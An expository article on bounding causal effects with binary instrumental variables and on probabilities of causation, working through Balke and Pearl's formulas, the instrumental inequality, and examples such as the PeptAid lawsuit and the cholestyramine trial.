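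| p(11.0) − p(10.1) − p(11.1) − p(01.0) − p(10.0) | p(11.0) + p(11.1) + p(10.1) + p(00.0) − p(10.0) |
| p(00.0) − p(00.1) − p(01.1) − p(01.0) − p(10.0) | p(00.0) + p(00.1) + p(01.1) + p(11.0) − p(01.0) |
| p(00.1) − p(00.0) − p(01.0) − p(01.1) − p(10.1) | p(00.1) + p(00.0) + p(01.0) + p(11.1) − p(01.1) |

The first row contains the natural bounds, and the first four rows together give the bounds that follow from Robins and Manski's argument. The last four rows are new. Balke and Pearl (1996) presented the formulas in a short chapter, *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data*, but later work usually cites the 1997 version in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

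Formulas of this kind grow quickly with the number of outcome values. Boushehrian and colleagues show that, with a binary treatment and instrument, the lower bound has 52 terms for three outcome values and 4,868 for six. They also prove that every term is needed, because each one alone gives the best bound for some data. This rules out getting sharp bounds from a short list of inequalities based on ordinary probability rules, as some researchers had hoped to do. The linear program grows much more slowly. It has 144 unknowns for six outcome values, so a solver can still easily find the bounds for a given data set.

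The binary formulas need more care when a treatment has more than two options. In an experiment on domestic violence in Minneapolis, police officers received a recommendation by lottery to arrest the suspect, send him away for eight hours (separation) or give advice, but they did not always follow it. Song, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Categorical Instrumental Variable Model*, warn against comparing advice with separation by deleting the arrests and applying the binary formulas. Officers arrested 18 of the 108 suspects assigned to advice and 26 of the 113 assigned to separation. The suspects arrested in one group may differ from those arrested in the other, so the remaining suspects may no longer be comparable across the two groups.

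### Where the extra terms come from

The table of weights proves that the new terms are valid but does little to explain why. In *Intuition for tight bounds under noncompliance* (2001), Battistin, a doctoral student, wrote to Pearl about the improvement on Manski's bounds. One explanation can be given in a few lines.

Patients in the drug arm who took the drug and recovered make up a share p(11.1). The drug helps some of them, and the rest would recover with or without it. Those who always recover would also do so in the no-drug arm, so their share is at most the recovery rate there, p(10.0) + p(11.0). The share whom the drug helps is therefore at least p(11.1) − p(10.0) − p(11.0). In the drug arm, patients whom the drug hurts either take it and fail to recover or avoid it and recover, so their share is at most p(01.1) + p(10.1). Subtracting this upper bound from the lower bound on the share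 helped gives the fifth lower term. Exchanging the arms, or starting from untreated patients who did not recover, gives the other three.

This argument carries a response type, which is a pair of outcomes, from one arm to the other, whereas the argument of Robins and Manski carries only one outcome at a time. This difference explains an apparent disagreement in the literature, where Balke and Pearl describe the earlier bounds as not tight, while Song and colleagues credit Robins and Manski, along with Balke and Pearl, with sharp bounds under different versions of the assumptions. If the analyst assumes only that Y₀ and Y₁ are each independent of Z, the first four rows cannot be improved. Random assignment justifies the stronger assumption that the pair (Y₀, Y₁) is independent of Z, and all eight rows then apply. Compliance types are convenient for setting up the program, but Boushehrian and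 colleagues show that the stronger assumption is enough, so a reader who doubts that every patient has a definite compliance type can still accept the bounds.

Balke and Pearl give an invented example in which the extra terms make a great difference:

| | Untreated, not recovered | Treated, not recovered | Untreated, recovered | Treated, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-drug arm (Z = 0) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
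| Drug arm (Z = 1) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

Assignment raises the share of takers by only 10 percentage points, and the natural bounds run from 0.10 to 1.00. Balke and Pearl print 0.55 as the upper natural bound, but that figure comes from the second row of the formulas. The tightest bounds from the first four rows are 0.10 and 0.55. With all eight rows, the lower bound also rises to 0.55, so the average effect is exactly 0.55.

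This result follows from the patient types. Nobody in the no-drug arm recovers, so no patients always recover. In the drug arm, everybody who takes the drug recovers and nobody else does, so the drug hurts nobody. The drug must therefore help the 55 per cent who recover in that arm. It cannot help more than that, because 45 per cent of patients in the no-drug arm took it and did not recover. The eight equations imply that the population consists of compliers whom the drug helps and defiers who never recover. Balke and Pearl admit that such a population would be very unusual.

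Defiers are essential to the example. Balke and Pearl prove that the natural bounds are sharp if nobody defies the assignment. Without defiers, the data must satisfy four inequalities: p(11.1) ≥ p(11.0), p(01.1) ≥ p(01.0), p(00.0) ≥ p(00.1) and p(10.0) ≥ p(10.1). When all four hold, the first row of the table is the tightest of the eight. The extra terms can therefore tighten the bounds only if the data violate one of these inequalities, which implies that some patients are defiers or that the instrument is invalid.

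This also means that ruling out defiers, a common assumption in economics, does not narrow the bounds on the average effect if the data are compatible with that assumption. If we also assume that the drug hurts nobody, which is the monotonicity assumption for X and Y, the lower bound rises to the intention-to-treat effect.

### Asking about one patient

The average effect concerns the whole population, but a lawsuit or a medical review is more likely to concern a patient whose history is known. For example, the question may be whether a patient who was assigned to the drug, took it and recovered would have recovered without it.

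Since she took the drug in the drug arm, she is a complier or an always-taker. Since she recovered with it, the drug helped her or she always recovers. Only in the latter case would she have recovered without the drug, so

P(Y₀ = 1 | Z = 1, X = 1, Y = 1) = (q₁₃ + q₃₃) / p(11.1).

A ratio is not normally a linear expression, but this denominator is a number that the data supply. The analyst can minimise and maximise the numerator by linear programming and then divide. In their 1994 paper, Balke and Pearl give formulas for the result. The numerator is at least the largest of

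0, p(11.1) − p(00.0) − p(11.0) and p(10.0) − p(01.1) − p(10.1),

and at most the smallest of

p(11.1), p(10.0) + p(11.0) and 1 − p(00.0) − p(10.1).

One minus this probability is the probability of necessity (PN) for patients assigned to the drug. In the invented example above, nobody in the no-drug arm recovers, so the second upper term is 0 and PN is exactly 1. Balke and Pearl use the same formulas in a fictitious lawsuit over an antacid called PeptAid. PN for everyone who took the drug and recovered, in either arm, is linear too. Its numerator weights the types from the two arms by P(Z = 1) and P(Z = 0), which are also known.

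Two kinds of query don't fit this pattern. The first kind conditions on something unobserved. For example, the average effect among compliers has the total share of compliers in its denominator, and that share is unknown unless the analyst rules out defiers.

The other arises when the answer depends on several mechanisms whose unobserved causes are independent. Balke and Pearl return to the firing squad and add a second rifleman, Dave, whose shot depends on the captain's signal but is otherwise independent of Bob's. The captain signals to shoot, Bob fires, and the prisoner survives. Whether the prisoner would have died if the captain had not signalled depends on how Bob and Dave each respond to the captain and how the prisoner's fate depends on both shots. These responses are independent, so the probability of any combination of them is a product of three unknown probabilities, and the expression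 to be optimised is a polynomial.

In the drug trial, by contrast, compliance and response may share unobserved causes, so each combination of the two has its own unknown probability and no probabilities need to be multiplied. Confounding makes the bounds easier to compute, but the data narrow them less.

With a polynomial, an ordinary search may stop at a local minimum or maximum. The reported interval would then be too narrow and could exclude the true value. Later methods for polynomial programs address this problem. Leaving Dave out of the model would simplify the problem, but Balke and Pearl show that dropping a variable before computing the bounds can widen them.

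### Data that no population could produce

Sometimes the linear program has no solution. In that case, no mixture of the sixteen types can produce the observed frequencies, so at least one of the assumptions about the instrument must be false.

That possibility surprised people in the field. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist had written in 1994 that the instrumental model is untestable even when Z is randomised, because the assumptions concern unobserved factors. Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, showed that they nevertheless restrict what can be observed. For each value x of the treatment, take the largest p(yx.z) over the arms for each outcome y, and add these maxima. The total cannot exceed 1:

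Σ_y max_z p(yx.z) ≤ 1 for every x.

Pearl named this the instrumental inequality. For a binary outcome, it follows from the bounds already derived. P(Y_x = 1) is at least the largest p(1x.z) and at most 1 minus the largest p(0x.z). If the inequality fails, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, and no value of P(Y_x = 1) satisfies both.

In a hypothetical trial, 60 per cent of patients in the no-drug arm obtain the drug anyway and do not recover, while 60 per cent in the drug arm take it and recover. The first result implies that at least 60 per cent of people would not recover with the drug, and the second that at least 60 per cent would. Because the arms are random samples of one population and no one could both recover and not recover with the drug, the two shares cannot add up to 120 per cent.

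When all three variables are binary, the inequality amounts to four conditions:

p(00.0) + p(10.1) ≤ 1

p(00.1) + p(10.0) ≤ 1

p(01.0) + p(11.1) ≤ 1

p(01.1) + p(11.0) ≤ 1

The design of the study can indicate which assumption failed. In a properly randomised trial, Z shares no cause with recovery, so a violation means that assignment affects recovery by some route other than the drug, such as a patient's distress at being assigned to treatment. If a good placebo excludes such routes, a violation points to selection bias, in which the arms contained different kinds of patients from the start. Pearl also notes that the inequality is related to Bell's inequality in quantum physics, which also limits the correlations that a hidden common cause can explain.

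Data can satisfy the inequality even when the instrument is invalid. If half of the patients in each arm take the drug, every frequency in the four conditions is at most 0.5, so no sum can exceed 1, however strong the direct effect of assignment on recovery. More generally, the conditions for a treatment x can fail only if the shares of patients taking x in the two arms sum to more than 1. The test therefore detects only large violations, in which recovery differs sharply between arms while most patients in both take the same treatment.

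With three binary variables, however, data that satisfy the four conditions cannot rule out the model. Balke and Pearl prove that any such frequencies can come from some mixture of the sixteen types. In the invented example with the exact effect of 0.55, p(01.0) + p(11.1) = 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, so those data only just satisfy the conditions.

With a third arm, the inequality no longer catches every impossible data set. Pearl's paper reports that the inequality is sufficient whenever X is binary, but Bonet (2001), in *Instrumentality Tests Revisited*, gives a counterexample with a binary treatment, a binary outcome and an instrument with three values. One version of it can be checked by hand:

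- In arm 1, half of the patients take the drug and half do not, and nobody recovers.
- In arm 2, half take the drug and recover, and the other half neither take it nor recover.
- In arm 3, half take the drug and do not recover, and the other half recover without it.

For each treatment, both maxima are 0.5, so the inequality holds. But arm 1 shows that at least half of the population would not recover with the drug, and arm 2 shows that at least half would, so each group is exactly half of the population. The untreated patients in arm 1 must then be the people who would recover with the drug, and those in arm 2 the people who would not. Neither group recovers without the drug, which implies that nobody would, yet half of the patients in arm 3 recover without it. The full linear program detects this contradiction because it combines the constraints from all the arms.

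Bonet also confirmed Pearl's conjecture that no test of this kind exists when the treatment is continuous. If each patient's exact dose depends on her assignment, her dose and unobserved characteristics together can be enough to identify her arm. A direct effect of assignment can then be mistaken for an effect of the dose, and no pattern in the data can distinguish the two.

An analyst willing to rule out defiers can apply a stricter test, using the four inequalities for data without defiers. The share of patients who take the drug and recover must be at least as large in the drug arm as in the no-drug arm, and so must the share who take it and do not recover. For patients who do not take the drug, both shares must be at least as large in the no-drug arm. The example with the exact effect passes the instrumental inequality but fails this test, because 45 per cent of the no-drug arm took the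 drug without recovering and nobody in the drug arm did.

Economists use this version most because they often estimate the average effect among compliers, which an instrument identifies only with an assumption such as the absence of defiers. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) traces the test to Balke and Pearl. It also describes software that uses machine learning to choose which groups of people to check for violations. A violation in any group refutes the combined assumptions, but does not show whether the group contains defiers or the instrument is invalid.

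## First applications: a liability case and a drug trial

Balke and Pearl applied their formulas to an invented lawsuit and a real drug trial. The data almost determine the drug's average effect in the lawsuit, but in the trial the bounds on that effect are 39 percentage points apart. The trial data give much narrower bounds for a question about one patient.

### The PeptAid case

In a hypothetical case from Balke and Pearl (1994), the marketer of an antacid called PeptAid mails free samples to a random 10 per cent of households in Stress, California. Researchers record who received a sample (Z = 1), who took PeptAid (X = 1) and who developed a peptic ulcer in the following month (Y = 1). Since Y = 1 is now the bad outcome, a negative effect means the drug protects against ulcers.

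| | Not taken, no ulcer | Taken, no ulcer | Not taken, ulcer | Taken, ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sample (Z = 0) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Sample (Z = 1) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Mr Smith received a sample of PeptAid, took it and got an ulcer, and he is suing the producer and the marketer. Simple comparisons support his case. Half of the people who took PeptAid got ulcers, against 26 per cent of the rest. The ulcer rate was 81 per cent among people who received a sample and 36 per cent among those who did not. The defence replies that people with stomach pain are more likely both to take antacids and to develop ulcers. That could explain the first comparison, but not the second, because the samples went out at random.

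The natural bounds on the average effect are 0.14 + 0.32 − 1 = −0.54 and 1 − 0.17 − 0.04 = 0.79. This interval is wider than the one without any instrument, because the samples reduced the share of people taking PeptAid from 64 to 31 per cent. Choosing the more informative group for each rate, as Robins and Manski's argument allows, narrows the interval to −0.36 to 0.01. The full set of formulas narrows it further, to −0.23 to −0.15.

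If nobody took PeptAid, the ulcer rate would be between 67 and 68 per cent. It is at most 68 per cent because 32 per cent of the group without samples did not take PeptAid and stayed well. It is at least 67 per cent because 67 per cent of the group with samples did not take it and fell ill.

To work out the ulcer rate if everybody took PeptAid, we call a person harmed if she would get an ulcer only if she took it, and protected if she would get one only if she didn't.

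- **Upper bound.** The people who would get an ulcer with PeptAid are those who would get one either way and those whom it harms. The first kind make up at most 36 per cent, the ulcer rate without samples. In the sample group, harmed people either took the drug and fell ill or did not take it and stayed well, so they make up at most 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. The total is at most 0.52.
- **Lower bound.** In the sample group, 81 per cent got ulcers. Taking PeptAid would have saved only the protected people among them. In the other group, protected people either took the drug and stayed well or did not take it and fell ill, so they make up at most 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36. At least 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 would therefore get an ulcer with PeptAid.

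The average effect is between 0.45 − 0.68 = −0.23 and 0.52 − 0.67 = −0.15. If everybody took PeptAid, the ulcer rate would be at least 15 percentage points lower than if nobody did.

At most 68 per cent of the sample group would get an ulcer without PeptAid. This includes the 67 per cent who did not take it and got one, so at most 1 per cent of the group took PeptAid and would have got an ulcer anyway. Even if all of these people did get an ulcer, they make up only 0.01/0.14, or about 7 per cent, of the 14 per cent who took PeptAid and fell ill. The probability that PeptAid was necessary for Mr Smith's ulcer is therefore at least 93 per cent.

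Both statements are true because PeptAid affects people differently. In their 1997 report, Balke and Pearl compute bounds on the share of each type and find four common ones:

| Takes PeptAid | Gets an ulcer | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Only if a sample arrives | Never | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Only if a sample arrives | Only with PeptAid | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Only if no sample arrives | Only without PeptAid | 0.31 to 0.32 |
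| Only if no sample arrives | Either way | 0.31 to 0.32 |

PeptAid protects about twice as many people as it harms, so its average effect is good. But Mr Smith took it and got an ulcer, so he is not one of the people it protects. He could be someone who would have had an ulcer either way, but nearly all of those people stop taking PeptAid when they receive a sample, and he took his.

In the story, the judge rules for Mr Smith, and the company withdraws PeptAid and starts looking for ways to recognise the people the drug harms. On these figures, the withdrawal is a mistake. When PeptAid is on sale and no samples are mailed, 36 per cent of people get ulcers, but 67 or 68 per cent would if the drug were unavailable. The mailing caused the harm by leading some people to take a drug that harmed them and a larger number to stop taking one that protected them, so the company only needed to stop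 sending samples.

### One per cent of slack

The 7 per cent figure depends on how close the data come to violating the instrumental inequality, a test for data that no population could produce. One of its conditions is that p(00.0) + p(10.1) cannot exceed 1, and here the sum is 0.32 + 0.67 = 0.99. The first term is the share of people who would stay well without PeptAid, and the second is the share who would fall ill without it. The remaining 0.01 is the numerator in Mr Smith's case.

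The claim against the marketer can be settled using the same 1 per cent. Mr Smith might have bought PeptAid without the sample and would then still have had the ulcer. But people who take PeptAid with or without a sample belong to neither of the two large groups, so they too must be in the remaining 1 per cent. The probability that he would have had an ulcer without the sample is therefore again at most 7 per cent.

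The interval for the average effect is also narrow because at most 6 per cent of people (0.04 + 0.02) would not take PeptAid whether or not they received a sample, so almost everyone's response to the drug shows up in one group or the other. The width of the interval is twice the slack plus this 6 per cent, or 0.08.

Suppose now that a few more or a few fewer of the people who received a sample and did not take it had fallen ill, with all other frequencies unchanged:

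| Not taken, ulcer (Z = 1) | Not taken, no ulcer (Z = 1) | Sum in the inequality | Average effect | Mr Smith's chance of an ulcer without PeptAid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.01 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.68 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.22 to −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.99 | −0.23 to −0.15 | 0 to 0.07 |
| 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.28 to −0.05 | 0 to 0.43 |
| 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.86 | −0.36 to 0.11 | 0 to 1 |

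A shift of five points raises the limit in Mr Smith's case from 7 to 43 per cent, and a shift of two points the other way refutes the model. If 0.32 and 0.67 were rounded survey results, the missing share could be anything from 0 to 0.02, so rounding could raise the limit to as much as 15 per cent, before any allowance for sampling error.

Balke and Pearl say they designed the case to make different methods of analysis disagree. It requires that about two thirds of a city's people would take an antacid if they were not sent a free one, but would not if they were. An investigator who found such data in practice would have reason to doubt the instrument first, since the parcels may have affected ulcers by some other route or the mailing may not have been random.

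### The cholestyramine trial

The real example comes from the Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, which randomly assigned people to cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or to a placebo. Balke and Pearl analysed 337 of the subjects in their 1997 report. The trial had measured both the dose taken and the change in cholesterol on continuous scales, so they had to turn each into a yes-or-no variable:

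- X = 1 if the patient was in the drug group and took at least 50 units of the drug, about halfway between the lowest and highest consumption.
- Y = 1 if cholesterol fell by at least 28 units. The starting level is a weighted average of one measurement before a recommended diet and one after it, and the final level is an average over several years of treatment.

| | Not taken, not improved | Taken, not improved | Not taken, improved | Taken, improved |
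|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo (Z = 0) | 0.919 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Cholestyramine (Z = 1) | 0.315 | 0.139 | 0.073 | 0.473 |

The lower bound on the average effect is 0.473 + 0.919 − 1 = 0.392, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.139 − 0.081 = 0.780. These are the natural bounds, and none of the other terms improves on them. The width, 0.388, equals the share of the drug group who took less than 50 units.

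We can split the average effect by compliance type, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) does for trials without defiers. Nobody on placebo could get the drug, so the patients are either compliers (61.2 per cent) or never-takers (38.8 per cent). The compliers contribute 0.465 to the average effect, which is the full difference in improvement between the drug and placebo groups. Among the never-takers, 19 per cent improved without the drug, and we don't know how many would have improved with it. Their contribution to the average therefore lies between −0.073, if none would have improved with the drug, and 0.315, if all would have.

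A direct comparison of people who took the drug with people who did not gives a difference of 0.662. That lies inside the bounds, but there is no good reason to trust it, because even among people given the placebo, those who took more of it had larger falls in cholesterol. Willingness to take the medicine is therefore associated with something else that lowers cholesterol.

For a patient who was assigned the drug, took it and improved, the trial gives a more precise answer to Mr Smith's kind of question. In the placebo group 8.1 per cent improved, so at most 8.1 per cent of the drug group would have improved without the drug. Even if all of them were among the 47.3 per cent who took it and improved, the chance that this patient would have improved anyway is at most 0.081/0.473, or 17 per cent. The full formula also subtracts the 7.3 per cent who improved without taking the drug, which lowers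 the bound to less than 2 per cent. But 17 per cent is the safer figure, because the lower bound depends on a difference of 0.008, or one or two patients, and the subtraction treats people who took 40 units as if they had taken none.

The cut-off at 50 units also weakens the result for the average effect. The guarantee of at least 39.2 points assumes that assignment affects cholesterol only through X, which is false if a patient benefits from 40 units. Balke and Pearl write that the guarantee "does not rest on any assumed model", but they also acknowledge this difficulty and say that the binary result cannot be translated directly into advice on treatment.

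They solve this by counting only people who took nothing as untreated and only those who took between 87 and 101 units as treated, and by assuming nothing about the doses in between. With a stricter requirement of a 38-unit fall in cholesterol, the effect lies between 0.262 and 0.868. This interval is 0.606 wide because 60.6 per cent of the drug group took some other amount. The analysis is more defensible but much less precise, and it still shows a benefit.

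Goetghebeur and Molenberghs (1996), in *Causal Inference in a Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial with Binary Outcome*, assume for the same trial that taking more cholestyramine never raises cholesterol, and they estimate how the response varies with the dose. In the binary analysis, an assumption of this kind would narrow the range by raising the lower bound from 0.392 to 0.465. If a reader knows only the differences between the two groups, 0.612 in drug-taking and 0.465 in improvement, the best available bounds widen to 0.077 and 0.853.

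### Screening, flu shots and genes

The most detailed later application concerns bowel cancer. Swanson, Holme and colleagues (2015), in *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials*, use a Norwegian trial with 98,792 participants, some of whom received an invitation to a single examination of the lower bowel. About two thirds of those invited attended, and nobody else had access to the screening. For people aged 55 to 64, the effect of screening on the ten-year risk of bowel cancer depends on the assumptions as follows:

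| Assumptions | Effect in percentage points | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.2 to 82.8 | 100 |
| The invitation is a valid instrument | −0.7 to 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Also, screening would not raise the risk among non-attenders | −0.7 to −0.2 | 0.5 |
| The invitation is valid, and the effect is equal in attenders and non-attenders | −0.3 | 0 |

The second interval is lopsided because the cancer is rare. Its lower end is useful to a health service because it limits the possible benefit to 0.7 points. Its upper end is reached only if every non-attender would have developed cancer if screened. A modest assumption excludes this implausible case. The trial's counts imply that screening lowers the average risk unless more than about 2.1 per cent of non-attenders would have developed cancer after screening, compared with the 1.5 per cent who did without it.

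An invitation may not be a perfect instrument either. Swanson and colleagues point out that the letter alone could make people more aware of cancer and change their habits.

The interval is much wider when the instrument has only a weak effect on treatment. *Analysis of the Binary Instrumental Variable Model* (Richardson and Robins, 2010) uses an experiment in which some doctors received a card asking them to remind patients about flu shots. Among the 2,861 patients, 31 per cent of those whose doctor received the card got a shot, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The published counts place the effect of a shot on the chance of staying out of hospital between −0.64 and 0.24, an interval of width 0.88 that excludes little. An instrument would have to change the treatment of almost everybody to reduce such an interval to a single value. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) cites a result by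 the economist James Heckman that the average effect is identified if some values of the instrument bring the probability of treatment close to 0 and others close to 1.

The same difficulty affects Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic variants as instruments. A variant that raised the share of people with some exposure from 30 to 35 per cent would leave bounds about 0.95 wide. This may be one reason the bounds were slow to be adopted there. The review *Usefulness of Mendelian Randomization in Observational Epidemiology* found no published study of a binary outcome that had used them. The bounds have been more promising in surgery. *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* compares several methods on a trial of an operation for holes in the retina. The methods gave similar results after one month, but after three and six months the bounds left a narrower range of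 uncertainty than the others.

Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables*, compare the sets of assumptions that researchers have combined with a binary instrument. Several of the useful assumptions concern people whose treatment differs from their assignment. An analyst can assume a limit on how badly never-takers would fare under treatment, as in the Norwegian trial, or that people who depart from their assignment are right, on average, to do so. Neither assumption follows from randomisation, so the analyst must defend it using knowledge of the subject.

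### What a linear estimate assumes

Most applied work with instruments reports a single number instead. The standard linear estimate divides the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on treatment. Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2024), in *Instrumental Variables with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects*, note that economists designed linear estimators of this kind for models in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone. For the four data sets above, the estimates are:

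| Data | Share treated, Z = 0 and Z = 1 | Sharp bounds | Width | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeptAid (invented) | 0.64, 0.31 | −0.23 to −0.15 | 0.08 | −1.36 |
| Cholestyramine | 0, 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Bowel screening, ages 55 to 64 | 0, 0.65 | −0.007 to 0.345 | 0.35 | −0.003 |
| Flu shots | 0.19, 0.31 | −0.64 to 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The PeptAid estimate is impossible, since no drug can lower a probability by 136 points. The samples raised the ulcer rate by 45 points, partly by harming people who started to take PeptAid and partly by removing protection from people who stopped. Using the linear formula means attributing the whole rise to the net fall of 33 points in the share of people taking the drug.

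The flu estimate fails a similar check, although it looks reasonable. In the group without reminders, 90.7 per cent of patients stayed out of hospital, and 81 per cent had not had a shot. If a shot raised each unvaccinated patient's chance of staying out of hospital by 12.5 points, then vaccinating everybody would keep 100.8 per cent of patients out of hospital, which is impossible. Either the effect varies between patients or the estimate is wrong by chance. Chance error is quite possible because the two groups' hospital rates differ by only 1.5 points.

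Estimating the average effect does not strictly require the effect to be identical for everyone. Swanson and colleagues explain in their 2018 review that it is enough for the average effect among treated people to be the same in both arms, and likewise among untreated people. In the cholestyramine and screening trials, this means that compliers and never-takers would benefit equally on average. The Norwegian data give some reason to doubt this. Without screening, 16.2 per cent of the never-takers died within ten years, compared with 7.0 per cent of the compliers, and people whose health differs this much may well respond differently.

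An analyst could instead assume that screening reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. This also gives a single estimate, but the two assumptions cannot both hold unless the effect is zero. For bowel cancer, both estimates round to −0.3 points. For deaths from all causes, assuming equal differences gives −0.3 points and assuming equal proportions gives −0.5, while the instrument alone only bounds the effect between −5.9 and 29.3.

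## Combining experimental and observational data, from 1999

When a court asks whether an exposure caused someone's illness, expert witnesses often answer with the excess fraction, which is the share of cases among exposed people beyond the number expected without the exposure. James Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in papers of 1988 and 1989 that the excess fraction does not in general equal the probability of causation. Their 1988 paper, *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, gives the example of a hypothetical group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the exposure. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 per cent.

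The radiation may have caused mutations in six of the 24 soldiers with leukaemia and had no effect on the rest, in which case it contributed to a quarter of the cases. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years. Without the radiation, six cases would then have occurred after the 20 years, and the other 18 would have occurred within them, but later than they did. In that case the radiation contributed to all 24. A perfect comparison group would show that 18 cases were to be expected without the radiation, but not which account is correct.

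The probability of necessity (PN) depends on the time limit in the same way. If the outcome is "leukaemia within 20 years", PN is 25 per cent on both accounts. A lawyer who wants to count earlier onset as harm must define the outcome as leukaemia by the date the plaintiff fell ill. The review *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* lists confusing the two quantities as a common fallacy.

Even with the outcome fixed, the excess fraction can differ from PN, because an exposure may protect some people while harming others, and exposed people may differ from unexposed people in other ways. Pearl's 1999 paper in *Synthese* set out assumptions that exclude both problems. Tian and Pearl then asked what can be concluded about PN without those assumptions from two sources of data, a randomised trial and observations of people who chose their own exposure.

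### Choice and response

Take a drug that may cause death. Write x for taking it and x′ for not taking it, y for death and y′ for survival. Because a trial overrides people's own choices, the analysis classifies them by both choice and response type:

| | Doomed (dies either way) | Harmed (dies only with the drug) | Protected (dies only without it) | Immune (lives either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
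| Chooses the drug | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
| Declines it | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |

Observational data give four sums:

P(x, y) = a₁ + a₂

P(x, y′) = a₃ + a₄

P(x′, y) = b₁ + b₃

P(x′, y′) = b₂ + b₄

A trial gives two more:

P(Y₁ = 1) = a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂

P(Y₀ = 1) = a₁ + a₃ + b₁ + b₃

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of harmed people, a₂ + b₂. The probability of necessity (PN) is a₂/P(x, y), and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is b₂/P(x′, y′). Tian and Pearl used Balke's computer program to solve this problem, though it is small enough to solve by hand.

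With trial data alone, PNS is at most P(Y₁ = 1) and at most P(Y₀ = 0), because harmed people die with the drug and survive without it. PNS is also at least P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1), because this difference equals the harmed share minus the protected share. Unless everybody or nobody in the trial dies without the drug, PN could still be anything from 0 to 1, because the people who would choose the drug and die could all be doomed or all be harmed.

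With observational data alone, PNS is at most P(x, y) + P(x′, y′), because anyone who would die only if they took the drug either took it and died or declined it and lived. The lower bound is 0. PN again has no bounds beyond 0 and 1, since the data don't show how people who took the drug would have fared without it.

The two sources together provide the missing piece. The trial's control group contains people who would have chosen the drug and people who would have declined it. Observational data give the deaths among decliners, and subtracting them leaves the deaths that the takers would have suffered without the drug:

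r = P(Y₀ = 1) − P(x′, y) = a₁ + a₃.

At most r of the population can be doomed takers. At least r − P(x, y′) must be, because any protected takers are among the takers who survived. Every taker who died was either doomed or harmed, so the harmed takers make up at least P(x, y) − r and at most P(x, y) − r + P(x, y′). Dividing by P(x, y) gives the bounds on PN:

max{0, [P(y) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(x, y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(Y₀ = 0) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)}.

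The numerator of the lower bound is the amount by which the population's death rate would fall if nobody took the drug. The same argument for decliners bounds PS:

max{0, [P(Y₁ = 1) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, [P(Y₁ = 1) − P(x, y)] / P(x′, y′)}.

No equation now ties the takers' types to the decliners' types, so a₂ and b₂ can reach their limits at the same time. The bounds on PNS are therefore the sums of the bounds on a₂ and b₂. Written out, the lower bound is the largest of

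0, P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1), P(y) − P(Y₀ = 1) and P(Y₁ = 1) − P(y),

and the upper bound is the smallest of

When experimental and observational data are combined, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), is at most the smallest of P(Y₁ = 1), P(Y₀ = 0), P(x, y) + P(x′, y′) and P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1) + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y).

### Do the two sources fit together?

The deaths that takers would suffer without the drug cannot be negative, and they cannot exceed the number of takers. This limits the trial result to P(x′, y) ≤ P(Y₀ = 1) ≤ 1 − P(x′, y′), and the same reasoning for the drug gives

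P(x, y) ≤ P(Y₁ = 1) ≤ 1 − P(x, y′).

An analyst who has a trial can use the bounds of Robins and Manski to check whether its subjects came from the same population as the people in the observational study. For example, if half the population takes a drug and half of the takers die, the death rate among people given the drug in a trial of that population must be between 25 and 75 per cent. A rate of 20 per cent would mean that the trial recruited healthier people, that one of the studies had errors, or that the drug works differently when a doctor assigns it.

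Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, avoids the first of these problems by drawing both kinds of data from one population. The paper uses a randomised preference trial, which assigns some people to a treatment by lottery and lets the rest choose. Political scientists have used this design with 7,298 respondents to study partisan media. The design still requires that a person's outcome under a treatment be the same whether or not they chose it, which can fail if people respond better to treatments they wanted.

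### The death of Mr A

Tian and Pearl illustrate their bounds with an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the manufacturer is facing a claim that the drug killed him. The manufacturer points to a trial in which the drug made little difference to death rates. The plaintiff replies that the trial averages over all patients, whereas Mr A chose the drug himself and died after taking it. Half of all patients choose the drug, and the figures are:

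| | Trial, with drug | Trial, without drug | Patients who chose the drug | Patients who declined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.028 |

Neither source seems to help the plaintiff. In the trial, the excess fraction is 0.002/0.016, or 12.5 per cent. Among patients who chose for themselves, those who took the drug died at one fourteenth the rate of those who declined it, so the drug appears protective.

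Since half of the patients choose the drug, P(x, y) = 0.001, P(x′, y) = 0.014 and the overall death rate P(y) is 0.015. The lower bound on PN is

(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1.

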